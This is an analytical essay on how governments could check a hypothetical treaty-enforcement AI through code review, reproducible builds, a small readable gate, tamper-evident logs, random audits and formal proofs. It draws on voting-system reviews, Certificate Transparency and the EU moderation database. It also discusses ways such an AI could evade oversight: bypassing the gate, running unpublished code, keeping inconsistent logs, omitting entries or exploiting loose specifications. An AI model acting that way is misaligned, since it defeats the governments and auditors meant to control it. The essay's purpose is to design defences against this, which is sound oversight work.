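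Judging elections is harder to delegate to regulators than judging medicines, because regulators get their authority from elected governments. Citizens who rely on officials to tell them that an election was fair are trusting people whose power may depend on the result. An enforcer strong enough to override every government would create a similar problem, since the bodies that certified it could keep working only if it let them. The comparison with aircraft would hold only if those bodies could still stop the enforcer from operating.

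## Who could read its code?

A licensing body that examined each new version of an enforcement AI would probably start with its code. Programmers who didn't write the code can still read it, unlike the weights of a neural network. But most citizens can't, and even specialists can read a faulty line without noticing the fault. Researchers have measured how often this happens in several experiments by giving people programs with flaws that the researchers, or other participants, already knew about.

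### Looking for known flaws

Researchers wrote Hack-a-Vote, a demonstration voting program of about 2,000 lines, for a computer-security course at Rice University. Each pair of graduate students altered a copy so that someone could rig or disrupt an election, then had a week to examine the altered copies from two other pairs.

Two pairs of students examined every copy. In results published in 2004, about two thirds of the alterations were found by both pairs, and only one was missed by all four students. If the pairs worked independently, each had roughly an 82% chance of finding any given alteration. In a few other cases, students noticed an alteration but misjudged what it would do.

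This is a good result, but the students had several advantages. They knew the original program, which was short and clearly written, and they knew that somebody had tampered with the copies. However, they weren't working full time, and the course rules didn't allow them to compare a copy directly with the original, which would have made the changes easy to find.

For a study published in 2013, another group of researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known security flaws. None found all seven. More experienced developers weren't necessarily more accurate, and developers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones. A ministry that hired the reviewer who reported the most flaws would probably get more false alarms too.

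People can miss a flaw even in a few screens of code. Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation*, asked 146 people, most of them software developers, to review about 140 lines of a program for managing employees' holidays. The code contained one security flaw, which for 80 participants was a mistake that appears in security textbooks. The other 66 reviewed code with a less familiar flaw. The program didn't reject negative numbers, so an employee could "buy" minus five days of holiday and be paid for them. Participants first reviewed the code without knowing the study was about security. The researchers then told them the code had a security flaw and let them look again.

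| | Textbook flaw (80 people) | Less familiar flaw (66 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Found it at first | 52 (65%) | 14 (21%) |
| Found it after the warning | 13 (16%) | 7 (11%) |
| Never found it | 15 (19%) | 45 (68%) |

Many of those who needed the warning said they had been looking for other kinds of mistakes, which seems to be common. *SeRe* (2026), a paper on security in code review, cites a finding that only 1% of reviewers' comments on Chromium, the public code behind Google's Chrome browser, concerned security. People reading an enforcement AI's code would at least be looking for abuse, but nobody could tell them whether it contained any, so they wouldn't know when to stop looking.

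The participants were volunteers rewarded with a $5 donation to charity, and few were security specialists. Those who reviewed code more often were more likely to find the flaw at first, so professional auditors would presumably do better. Even if each reader had only a 21% chance of finding the flaw, there would be about a 99% chance that at least one of 20 independent readers found it, though that chance would be lower if they shared a blind spot. *SeRe* also cites a study of 3,126 open-source projects in which those with more thorough review had fewer security flaws, while the number of reviewers made little difference. Projects that review thoroughly may also be better run in other ways, but this is some reason to prefer a few careful readings to many quick ones.

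### Eight people and 800,000 lines

An enforcement AI would almost certainly have far more than 2,000 lines of code. A closer comparison is California's 2007 review of voting systems from three manufacturers. In that review, 42 researchers read source code and documents and tried to break into the machines. In *California voting systems code review now released*, Blaze (2007) describes leading the team of eight that read the Sequoia system's code.

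The Sequoia code had more than 800,000 lines, and Blaze's team had less than two months, including a first week in which the code hadn't arrived. By the end, they were working around the clock in a small, locked, windowless room. In the Rice course, each pair of students had read two 2,000-line copies in a week. At that pace, eight people would have needed about 50 weeks to read the Sequoia code, but Blaze's team had about seven.

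The reviewers still found serious weaknesses in all three manufacturers' systems. Most were elementary mistakes, and Blaze was surprised at how easy they were to find. All three systems had already passed certification, which Blaze could not explain. Voters could evidently learn very little about the code from its official approval.

Even so, Blaze says that no review can find every bug, and thinks a well-disguised backdoor would be almost impossible to detect. The review could therefore show that the systems were insecure, but finding nothing would not have shown that they were secure. This limit would matter more to some of an enforcer's audiences than to others. A government contesting one shutdown may need only one relevant mistake, which a team like Blaze's might well find. But a major power deciding whether to entrust its security to the enforcer needs to know that there is no backdoor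 anywhere, and no team could promise that after reading the code.

Unlike a small state, California could also recruit experts from around the country and, through its Secretary of State, stop counties from using the machines.

### Old flaws in public code

The California reviewers had to keep the manufacturers' code secret. An enforcer could instead publish its code, as open-source projects do, and hope that someone would find the mistakes. But in 2026, AI systems found serious flaws that had been in widely used public code for years.

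Public code may have few careful readers, even if millions of people use it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes two old flaws that its model Claude Mythos Preview found in such code. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, that would have let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. The other was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many programs use to process video. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching the problem. PC Gamer's *Anthropic's new Claude Mythos AI model has apparently found thousands of vulnerabilities* quotes a statement that every human who had reviewed the code had missed it too, but it is unclear how many people that was.

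The most alarming case came in October, when governments warned website owners about two critical flaws in PHP, an open-source programming language used on nearly 70% of websites. Sabin (2026), in *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code*, reports that the flaws had existed for decades, that researchers found them partly with an OpenAI model, and that attackers could use them to take over a web server without a password. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws*, however, refers to a two-year-old bug that had stumped human developers, so somebody may have noticed part of the problem earlier without seeing how dangerous it was. According to researchers at the security firm Wiz quoted by Sabin, showing that an attacker could exploit the flaws took an exceptionally complex series of steps.

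These were accidents, and developers fixed them once they knew about them. Still, they suggest that the age of published code is poor evidence that anyone has read it carefully. AI has made such searches much easier. In *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before* (Otto, 2026), a reporter with no coding experience used two free models to find a critical flaw in a WordPress plugin in six hours. But attackers can use AI too. After the PHP announcement, some website owners took their sites offline until they could install the fix. Switching off an enforcement AI for a day would be much riskier, because violators could act while it was off.

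Smart contracts are probably a harder test of public code. These are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency on a shared public record called a blockchain, and anyone who finds a mistake in one may be able to take the money. The DAO was an investment fund that ran on a smart contract. Its code was public, and a security firm had reviewed it, but in June 2016 an attacker took cryptocurrency worth about $50 million. In November 2025, attackers took more than $100 million from Balancer, a trading platform whose public contracts several firms had audited.

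The readers of these contracts had the complete code, relevant expertise and a strong financial reason to look. The programs were also shorter than a voting system's. But two famous failures can't show how often audits work, because thefts make the news and contracts that safely hold large sums for years don't. Most of the network's users also agreed to alter the shared record and return the DAO investors' money, a remedy that victims of an enforcement AI might lack.

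### Is this the program that is running?

Even a perfect review is of little use if the enforcer runs a different program from the one it published. This reportedly happened with voting machines in at least one American election in the early 2000s, when many of them ran software versions that nobody had certified.

Computers don't usually run code in the form people read. Programmers write source code, and a tool called a compiler turns it into a file the computer can run. Compiling the same source code on two computers often produces slightly different files, because the compiler may include incidental details such as the time or the name of a folder. So if a government compiled the enforcer's source code and got a different file from the one the enforcer runs, it couldn't tell whether the difference mattered.

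Reproducible builds solve this part of the problem. The developers remove the incidental differences, so that anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets exactly the same file. A government could then check the enforcer's software in four steps:

1. It downloads the source code that its experts reviewed.
2. It compiles the code with the specified tools.
3. It calculates the file's fingerprint, a short code that in practice differs for every file.
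4. It compares this with the fingerprint of the file that the enforcer is running.

The first three steps need only competent programmers and a compiler that nobody has compromised. The fourth is much harder, because a dishonest enforcer could report the right fingerprint while running something else. A state could take apart a monitoring device in its own data centre, but not the machines at the enforcer's headquarters. Inspectors could examine those machines, or special chips could record which software had started, but the state would then have to trust the inspectors or the chips' manufacturer.

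Fingerprints are less informative about neural networks. They could usefully show that the enforcer used the same weights in China as in the small state, but they could not show how a network with those weights behaves.

Governments also need to know which version of the code they are reading. *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) discusses research into "backport gaps", where developers have fixed a security flaw in a project's main code but not in a released version. Someone who reads only the main code could wrongly conclude that the released version is fixed too. In the invented shutdown case, the ministry's engineers would need the version that was running at 01:52 that morning. The enforcer could make this easy by recording its software's fingerprint in every log entry and keeping the source code of every old version available.

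### Every update restarts the review

Software changes often, and AI seems to be making it change faster. Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026) reports that Canonical, the company behind the Ubuntu operating system, has moved to a two-week cycle for its stable updates because AI is finding so many bugs. If an enforcement AI were updated on the same schedule, at least three newer versions would be out by the time a team like Blaze's finished reading the first.

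Reviewers can save time by reading only the changes, a shortcut so effective that the Rice students weren't allowed to use it. But it works only if somebody has reviewed the earlier version thoroughly, and even then a small change can make an old, harmless line dangerous. If the update retrains a neural network, the comparison produces only a long list of changed numbers.

Update opacity occurs when experts can't explain why a new version of an AI system gives a different output from the old one for the same input. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) examines how this affects the system's users. A doctor might learn over several years when to rely on a diagnostic system, and an update could make part of that knowledge wrong without the doctor knowing. The information needed to understand the change may not exist, may be unavailable at the time, or may be too technical for the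 doctor to use.

Disclosing every change would overload users, so Ferrario and Hatherley propose thresholds for deciding which changes matter enough to disclose, and to whom. This seems sensible for a hospital, though the proposal is conceptual and illustrated with only one medical example. An enforcer would have a reason to set the thresholds too high, so another body should set them.

Governments could also test an update without understanding it. Perhaps the readings that scored 0.31 in the shutdown case would have scored 0.60 a month earlier, before an update. If the enforcer had to keep its old versions working, the ministry could ask an independent laboratory to run the same readings through both. The result would show that the update had changed the verdict on the data centre from acceptable to unacceptable, though it wouldn't explain either score. That would be a strong point in an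 appeal, and a court could understand it.

Changing the code less often would help too. An enforcer's charter might allow changes to the code that applies the rules only twice a year, after governments have had 90 days to review them. Urgent security fixes couldn't wait that long, so the enforcer would have to install them first and let governments review them afterwards. The enforcer might then describe a change to the rules as a security fix to avoid the wait, so another body would have to decide which changes were security fixes.

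### A core small enough to read

The most promising remedy is to give people much less code to read. Ka-Ping Yee, a member of Blaze's team, wrote Pvote, a voting program of only 460 lines. Officials prepare the ballot's screens and sound recordings in advance, so the program in the voting machine only presents them and records the voter's choices. People can inspect the prepared ballot before the election without reading the software that produced it.

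Pvote's reviewers knew that one region of about 100 lines held at least one deliberately planted bug. A licensing body could also plant bugs every time it reviewed an enforcer. If its reviewers found six of ten planted bugs, it would have some idea of how many real ones they had missed, though real ones might be harder or easier to spot.

An enforcement AI couldn't fit into 460 lines, but part of it could. Designers could place a small program, which might be called a gate, between the AI and the switches that it controls. The AI could recommend a shutdown, but only the gate could order one, and the gate would check a few simple conditions first. The parts of an enforcer would probably divide like this:

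| Part of the enforcer | Could it be small enough to read? |
|---|---|
| Comparing a confidence score with the threshold and counting failed checks | Yes |
| Limiting how many shutdowns it can order in a day and how long each one lasts | Yes |
| Checking that the required officials have signed an order | Mostly, although the cryptography needs code of its own |
| Recording an order in the log before sending it | Yes, but storing and copying the log takes more code |
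| Letting states suspend the enforcer | Yes, preferably on separate hardware |
| Producing a confidence score from sensor readings | No, if a neural network does it |
| Searching for hidden data centres or pathogen laboratories | No |
| Deciding what the treaty means in an unusual case, such as alleged extortion | No |

The gate could limit the damage from a wrong score, even though it couldn't check whether a score of 0.31 was right. If it allowed no more than three shutdowns a day, and each lapsed after ten days unless inspectors confirmed it, a faulty or malicious network couldn't use the gate to switch off a continent's chips overnight. A government could rely on those limits without understanding the network.

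Almost every government could also afford to hire its own reader for a short program, and to hire one again after each update, because at the Rice students' pace one person could read 500 lines in a day or two. Formal proofs are easier to produce for small programs too. But even a short program can have flaws that readers miss. In the experiment by Braz and colleagues, 60 of 146 people never found the flaw in about 140 lines.

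The gate would also depend on other software. Pvote's 460 lines are written in Python, so they need a much larger program to run them, and usually an operating system. A flaw in either could undermine the readable code. Designers could reduce this problem by running the gate on a very simple computer that does nothing else, which is probably worth the inconvenience for a device that can shut down a country's data centres.

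A gate would restrain an enforcement AI only if the AI had no other way to act. A system that reads sensors and recommends shutdowns should be fairly easy to confine. The superintelligence in Neyman's night-watchman proposal would be much harder to confine, because it would have to stop invasions and rival AIs, and could presumably break into a data centre's network or persuade an operator to cut the power. Either action would bypass the gate, so the 500 lines that every government had read would have no effect.

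## Who could read its logs?

A gate would limit what an enforcement AI could do through its official switches, but governments would still need its log to find out when and why it used them. Since the enforcer keeps the log, it could go back and change an awkward entry. Cryptography offers a good defence against this, but it doesn't help anyone read the entries, which could number in the billions.

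### Thirty hashes for a billion entries

The fingerprints that identify a version of a program, also called hashes, can protect a log too. If someone changes even one character of the data, the hash function that calculates them gives a completely different result. A log with eight entries would work like this:

1. The operator calculates the hash of each entry.
2. It joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves four hashes.
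3. It does the same again to get two hashes, and once more to get one. This last hash, the root, depends on every entry.
4. It signs the root and publishes it.

Suppose a government has a copy of entry 3 and wants proof that it is in the log. The operator supplies three hashes: one for entry 4, one for entries 1 and 2 together, and one for entries 5 to 8. The government hashes its copy, combines the result with each of the three in turn, and compares the final hash with the published root. If the entry in the log gave a different time or score from the government's copy, the final hash wouldn't match the root.

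A similar proof shows that the operator has only added entries. Suppose the government saved the root when the log had four entries, and it now has eight. The operator supplies the hash for entries 5 to 8, and the government combines it with the old root. The result should match the new root. If the operator had altered entry 2 in the meantime, it would not match. Logs of other lengths need a few more hashes.

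Each time the log doubles, the proof that it contains a given entry grows by one hash. For a log of a billion entries, the proof is therefore about 30 hashes long, which is less than a kilobyte with the usual 32-byte hashes, and a phone could check it almost instantly.

A dishonest operator could still keep two logs and show them to different governments. But the logs' roots would differ, so governments that compared them would notice, and the operator's signatures would prove the deception to everyone else. *SoK* (2023), a survey of log-based transparency, cites work by Chase and Meiklejohn showing that under this design an operator can't show people inconsistent versions without being caught, and nobody can frame an honest operator. If an operator promises to include an event and then leaves it out, others can prove that too.

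*Right to History* (2026) proposes recording the actions of AI agents in the same kind of log, so an enforcer's designers wouldn't have to invent one. They would still need to consider that a very capable AI might find a weakness in the hash function. Using two unrelated hash functions would be an easy precaution.

### What the enforcer never logged

Reading a billion entries at ten seconds each would take about 2.8 million hours, or nearly 1,400 years for one person working 2,000 hours a year. AI systems could read the entries much faster, but governments would need to be able to trust them to do it.

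Even a reader with unlimited time would see only what the enforcer recorded. The hashes protect an entry from undetected changes once it is logged, whether or not it is true. If a faulty sensor reports that a data centre is drawing twice its real power, the log will preserve the wrong figure. If the enforcer slows a country's network connection without recording it, the log will still pass every check.

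Receipts could help with missing entries. When a log's operator accepts an entry, it can return a signed promise to add the entry to the log by a deadline. Web browsers already reject many website certificates that come without such receipts. Chips in a monitored data centre could similarly ignore any shutdown order without proof that it was in the public log. The device that checked the proof would be on the state's own territory, where the state's engineers could take it apart. However, an enforcer could cut the electricity supply without sending the chips an order.

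It is harder to prove that the enforcer ignored something. If it notices a violation in a friendly country and does nothing, there is no order for any device to reject. The rules could require log entries at fixed times, such as the result of an hourly check on every registered data centre, so that a missing entry would be obvious. But the enforcer could still enter a false result, and the schedule wouldn't cover a secret data centre.

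### Reading a random sample

Auditors can learn a lot about a log without reading all of it. Suppose that one entry in 10,000 records an abuse, and an auditor reads n entries chosen at random. The calculation is the same as for several independent readers, with entries in place of readers. The chance of finding at least one abuse is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^n

This reaches 95% at about 30,000 entries, which would take one person 83 hours, or roughly two weeks of work. The rarer the abuse, the larger the sample has to be:

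| Abusive entries in a log of one billion | Entries to read for a 95% chance of finding one | Time at ten seconds an entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 (one in 1,000) | 3,000 | 8 hours |
| 100,000 (one in 10,000) | 30,000 | 83 hours |
| 1,000 (one in a million) | 3 million | 4 working years |
| 1 | 950 million | 1,300 working years |

Sampling is therefore good at finding common abuses, such as routinely checking some countries more harshly than others, but it is very unlikely to catch a single decisive one. If only one of the billion entries shows the enforcer disabling its off switch, a sample of 30,000 has about a 1 in 33,000 chance of including it.

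These figures assume that the auditor recognises every abuse in the sample. An auditor who recognised only one in five would need to read about 150,000 entries instead of 30,000. False alarms would also take time to check. If the auditor wrongly flagged one harmless entry in 1,000, the sample of 30,000 would produce about 30 false alarms and, on average, three real abuses.

The enforcer must also be unable to find out in advance which entries the auditor will read. It should have to publish the root, which fixes the contents of the log, before the entries are chosen. The auditor could then use numbers from a public lottery draw to pick the entries.

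Auditors should read all of the most important entries instead of relying on a random sample. If the billion entries included 500 shutdown orders, one auditor could spend an hour on each in about three months. Auditors could then sample the rest at random to help check whether the entries that the enforcer had labelled as routine really were.

### Certificates for websites

The best-known system of tamper-evident logs protects websites. When a browser connects to a bank's website, it checks a certificate, a digital document showing that it has reached the real site. Organisations called certification authorities issue these certificates, and a browser generally accepts one from any authority on its list. A single careless or hacked authority can therefore put every website at risk. In 2011, hackers broke into the Dutch authority DigiNotar and issued hundreds of false certificates.

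Certificate Transparency was a response to that attack. Authorities record the certificates they issue in public logs, and many browsers reject a certificate without proof that at least two logs have accepted it. An authority can still issue a false certificate, but the website's owner can find out about it if someone checks the logs.

Few owners could search the logs by themselves. Li, Lin and colleagues calculated in *Certificate Transparency in the Wild* (2019) that following even the smallest sufficient set of logs meant processing about 5 million records, or 28 gigabytes, a day. By 2022 there were about 15 million new records a day, according to *Certificate Transparency Revisited* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2024). Most owners therefore rely on monitors, services that copy the logs and search them for certificates in a customer's name.

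Li and colleagues tested five monitors on 6,000 websites. They had no complete list of certificates, so they compared each monitor's results with all the certificates the five had found. No monitor returned complete results for every site. For the 1,000 most popular sites, the monitors missed between 12.6% and 52.3% of the known certificates. The monitors did much better on less popular sites, where the best one missed 1% or less in all five groups tested.

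Andrew Ayer, who founded one of the monitors, SSLMate, disputes these results. In the mailing-list thread *Reliability of Monitors*, which Kimura (2023) started, Ayer says that the researchers read only the first page of SSLMate's longer answers, counted duplicates it deliberately omits as missing, and never showed Ayer a valid certificate that was missing. Ayer has a business to defend, but the complaint is specific, and reading only the first page would distort the results most for popular sites, which have the most certificates. Ayer also says that the researchers took some of this feedback into account, so it is unclear how much of the 47% they reported for SSLMate reflects real failures.

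A smaller test by Li and colleagues is more convincing because they knew which certificates the monitors should return. They obtained 102 certificates for their own web addresses and searched for them in all five monitors. Four monitors, including SSLMate, returned every certificate within eight hours. Facebook's monitor was still missing 21 after about four weeks.

Sun and colleagues later ran a 52-day trial on six monitors and found 14 potential flaws. One monitor treated capital and small letters as different, so an attacker could have hidden a false certificate by writing the address as "WwW.fAceBOoK.cOm". The researchers propose "watchers" that would compare the monitors' answers with one another, since nobody in the existing system had the job of checking them. A small state that relied on someone else's search tool for an enforcer's log would need a similar check.

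### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

Website owners can miss a false certificate even when the logs work perfectly. The internet company Cloudflare runs a service at the address 1.1.1.1 that millions of devices use to locate websites. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian certificate authority Fina issued twelve certificates for that address without Cloudflare's permission, apparently for internal tests. Fina put them in the public logs, where anyone could have found them.

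Cloudflare didn't notice the certificates for more than 18 months. Someone raised the issue on the forum Hacker News on 1 September 2025. Outsiders sent Cloudflare two reports over the next two days, but its staff misjudged both. They began to investigate only after an outside researcher posted *Incident Report* (Zhang, 2025) on a public mailing list. Fina had already cancelled nine of the twelve certificates, some within minutes of issue, and it cancelled the other three the next morning.

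Few organisations were better placed to catch this than Cloudflare, which operates certificate logs and runs a service that warns customers about unexpected certificates. In *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), it admits to three failures. Its warning system didn't cover certificates for numerical addresses. It hadn't filtered the warnings well enough for staff to keep up with them. It also hadn't switched them on for all of its own addresses, because there were so many.

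Cloudflare also calls the discovery "a lucky one", because most software that looks up website locations doesn't require certificates to be in the logs. Fina could have left these certificates out, and any such software that trusted Fina would still have accepted them. An attacker would also have needed to intercept a victim's connection to misuse them, and Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had done so.

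### 3.8 billion moderation decisions

The European Union has a public record that looks more like an enforcer's log. Its Digital Services Act requires online platforms to report each decision to remove or restrict a user's content, with reasons, to a public database. A copy of the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* page saved in September 2026 lists 3,804,771,378 decisions by 367 platforms in 180 days. Automated systems made 43% of them without human involvement. One person reading an entry every ten seconds would need about 5,300 working years to read them all.

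Even then, the reader couldn't tell whether a particular decision was right, because the database leaves out the content for privacy reasons. The stated reasons don't help much. *Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024) analysed 131 million records from ten days in 2023 and found that 99.8% cited the platform's own terms of service rather than a law. Platforms also choose from 17 categories, including one for any other violation of their terms. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (Ranucci, Leijten and Graus, 2026) points out that almost anything a platform bans violates its terms, so the platform can often choose between a specific label and a vague one that is equally true.

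Researchers have still found uses for the database, mainly by comparing it with other sources. In *The DSA Transparency Database*, Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023) checked 353 million records against reports that eight social media platforms had published separately. X submitted about 466,000 records in 100 days, but its own report listed 2.05 million actions in a partly overlapping period of 54 days. X reported that it had automated most of its actions on accounts, but marked none of them as automated in the database. For TikTok, the share of automatic removals was 95% in the database and 45% in its report.

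A follow-up, *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026), covered the second half of 2025, after the Commission had standardised the platforms' reports. TikTok submitted nothing to the database on 36 days, and X submitted almost nothing for the first 56 days. YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has about 18 million residents.

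Researchers disagree about the database's value. Groesch, Birrer and colleagues (2025), in *Big data, small answers*, conclude that it falls short of its legal objectives. *Trading nuance for scale*, which drew on 439 million records, finds that it is useful to researchers and civil society groups despite its shortcomings. Both conclusions seem right. The database helped outsiders show that some platforms' figures contradicted each other, but they couldn't tell from it which figure was correct or whether a platform had treated anyone unfairly.

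The people whose content was removed are better placed to check a decision, because the law requires platforms to send them the reasons directly and they already know what they posted. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems, and the platforms reversed about 30% of them, or nearly 50 million. People with good cases are presumably more likely to appeal, so this doesn't mean that 30% of all decisions were wrong. But no reader of the public database could have obtained these reversals from the records alone.

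### Nuclear-test data

Readers of data from the nuclear-test-ban organisation in Vienna (CTBTO) have a clear interest in it, but their abilities vary widely. Many rely on the training and equipment that the organisation offers to national data centres. CTBTO (2026) says that it often teaches in local languages and that it installed equipment in a range of states during 2025.

Governments also have reasons to use the data between nuclear tests. The Astana Times' *Nuclear Test Ban Body Maintains Meaningful Engagement with Holdout States* quotes the organisation's head as saying that states use the data every day to manage natural disasters. This probably helps a national centre keep its staff and budget. It also gives analysts practice, because someone who looks at earthquakes every week can better recognise an unusual signal.

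An enforcement AI's log would have fewer everyday uses. A record of chip checks might help a government plan its electricity supply, but it couldn't be used for tsunami warnings. The treaty would therefore have to fund the training, and the funding should last as long as the enforcer does.

### Giving each entry a reader

People are more likely to use a log when they have a stake in what it contains, get an automatic alert about the entries that concern them, and have a baseline to compare those entries with. The existing systems provide these to different degrees:

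| Record | Who has a stake | Alert | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website certificates | The website's owner | Yes, if the owner uses a monitor | The certificates the owner ordered |
| The 1.1.1.1 certificates | Cloudflare | None for numerical addresses | The certificates Cloudflare ordered |
| EU moderation database | Mostly regulators and researchers | None for a particular decision | The platforms' own reports, but not the content |
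| Notices to the platforms' users | The person whose content was restricted | The notice itself | What that person posted |
| Nuclear-test data | Governments | Depends on the national centre | Earthquakes and other ordinary events |

Three systems and one mishap are too few to establish a general rule, but the 1.1.1.1 case is especially informative. Cloudflare had a strong interest in the certificates and knew which ones it had ordered, yet it didn't notice the others for a year and a half because it got no alert.

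Much of an enforcer's log could be divided among readers in the same way. Software in each country could watch for entries about that country's data centres and compare them with local meter readings, orders received and power cuts. In the invented shutdown case, the software could have alerted the ministry when the first check failed, before the chips went off. The ministry would also have known which few hundred of the 40 million entries to read. The alerts would have to be rare enough for people to take them seriously, since too many alerts were part of Cloudflare's problem.

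This arrangement wouldn't expose favours, because a favoured country would keep quiet and a rival couldn't compare the log with the meters inside that country's data centre. Independent auditors would therefore have to inspect random samples of both data centres and log entries.

Somebody should also test whether the alerts work. Li and colleagues suggest that authorities regularly issue test certificates to see whether monitors find them. An outside body could similarly place a harmless test entry about each country in the enforcer's log every few months and ask governments to report it within a day. It should hide the results from the enforcer, which would otherwise have a list of the governments that weren't watching.

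## Who could check its proofs?

A formal proof can cover everything an enforcement AI's code could ever do, while a log can show only what the AI has already done. A computer can check every line of the proof, which could make proofs useful to a small state with two engineers. But somebody still has to read the statement that the proof establishes, because a valid proof can establish something of little use.

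### A small checker for a long proof

Proofs on paper leave out steps that an expert reader can fill in. A formal proof includes every step, and each must follow from earlier ones by one of a short list of rules. One rule is that if A is true, and A implies B, then B is true.

Many mathematicians now write formal proofs in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that Lean relies on one small trusted component, the kernel, to check every proof. If the kernel works properly, it will reject false steps, whether deliberate or accidental, no matter who wrote the proof or how. A reader can therefore trust one short program instead of a proof that may run to millions of lines.

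Producing such proofs used to be very slow. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its AI had written a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. That proof was 13 million lines long. An enforcer's designers could probably get proofs about much of its ordinary code, so the shortage would be of people who can judge what the proofs are worth.

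### Every action has a warrant

Suppose a charter requires a proof that the enforcer never acts without a warrant. The designers write the specification like this:

For every action, there is a warrant that covers it.

They prove it, and every checker accepts the proof. But the specification doesn't mention time, so it is also true of a system that shuts down a data centre on Monday and issues the warrant on Tuesday. Nor does it require different warrants for different actions, so a single warrant for "all measures necessary to enforce the treaty" would satisfy it for ever. The designers could close these gaps one at a time:

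| Specification | What it would still allow |
|---|---|
| Every action has a warrant | Issuing the warrant the day after the shutdown |
| The warrant must come before the action | One warrant, issued on the enforcer's first day, for everything it ever does |
| It must also name one site, one kind of action and an expiry date | The enforcer signing its own warrants |
| A court must also sign it | Slowing a data centre's network for a week and not counting this as an action |

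The designers could close the last gap by counting every signal the enforcer sends to outside hardware as an action. But then the enforcer would need a warrant for each routine check, and a court that receives ten thousand requests a day will probably approve them without reading them.

None of this requires advanced mathematics. A lawyer and a programmer working together could find all four gaps if they read the specification as an adversary would. Governments could also offer a prize for the most abusive program that still satisfies a draft specification. This seems a better test than asking experts whether the draft looks right, because the winning program would show everyone what the draft allows.

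### Does anyone need to understand the proof?

In 1979, the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis published a famous attack on proving programs correct. They argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem after colleagues have read the proof, explained it to others, simplified it and used the result in their own work, not merely because a proof exists. This process also exposes many mistakes. They thought nobody would do this for proofs about programs, because those proofs are long and dull. They also expected the specification of a real program to be nearly as long and complicated as the program itself.

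Machine checking answers the first part of this objection. In 2020 the mathematician Peter Scholze still had small doubts about a proof that had occupied him for much of 2019, and asked others to formalise it. A team led by Johan Commelin did so. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, says they verified and simplified the proof without fully understanding it. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) adds that mathematicians can build on work by people they have never met, because Lean has checked it.

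The second part of the objection has held up better. A proof checker can't verify that a definition means what its author intended, and people mostly discover bad definitions by using them. Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, has over 100,000 definitions and more than 700 contributors, who have reason to notice when a definition gives unexpected results. An enforcer's definition of "warrant" would have far fewer users, mainly the enforcer itself.

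### What seL4 proves and assumes

The best-known proof about a working program concerns seL4, an operating system's core, which controls what every other program on the computer may do. In 2009 its developers proved that about 8,700 lines of C code did only what their specification allowed. The proof had about 200,000 lines and took roughly 20 person-years, including time spent building tools. It exposed 144 defects in the code, where earlier testing and use had found 16.

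The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and about 600 lines of assembly code worked correctly. Later work removed the assumption about the compiler for some processors. The proofs also don't rule out every timing leak, in which one program infers secret information from how long another takes.

At the same ratio of proof to code, the 500-line gate between an enforcer and its switches would need about 11,500 lines of proof, which is easily feasible in 2026. The proof's list of assumptions would matter more, and a government's engineers could read it in an afternoon. They would want to know who made the chip and who wrote the software that delivers sensor readings to the gate.

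Mistakes tend to turn up in such places. Pedro Fonseca and colleagues (2017) examined three systems whose developers had proved that groups of computers would stay in agreement about shared data. They found 16 bugs, some of which could crash a server or give users wrong results. Most were where the verified code met unverified code, such as the parts that handled files and network messages, and a few were in the specifications and the verification tools. They found none in the verified protocols for reaching agreement.

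These were research prototypes, and the absence of protocol bugs is fairly good evidence that proofs work where they apply. An enforcer's decision, though, could depend on parts of the system that its proofs don't cover. A proof might guarantee that the gate sends no shutdown order until three checks have failed, while an unverified network driver reports every lost message as a failed check.

### 722 manuscripts

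In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with full or partial solutions to 372 problems. This gave mathematicians far more proofs than they could read. OpenAI says in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that the average result took computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, its most expensive chatbot service. Mathematicians advising the company called the release "the beginning, not the completion" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI maths release*).

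OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and that the other two relied on the same construction. OpenAI announced the error, but it is unclear whether its own staff or an outside reader noticed it first. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, and Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that there are probably more errors.

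About 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean. The three withdrawn papers had none. Formalising them would very likely have exposed the mistake, because a proof checker catches sign errors.

But for about 38 of the 290 theorems that had some Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper, for example, proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, but a reader who saw a list of papers marked "checked in Lean" could easily have assumed that a computer had checked all the main results.

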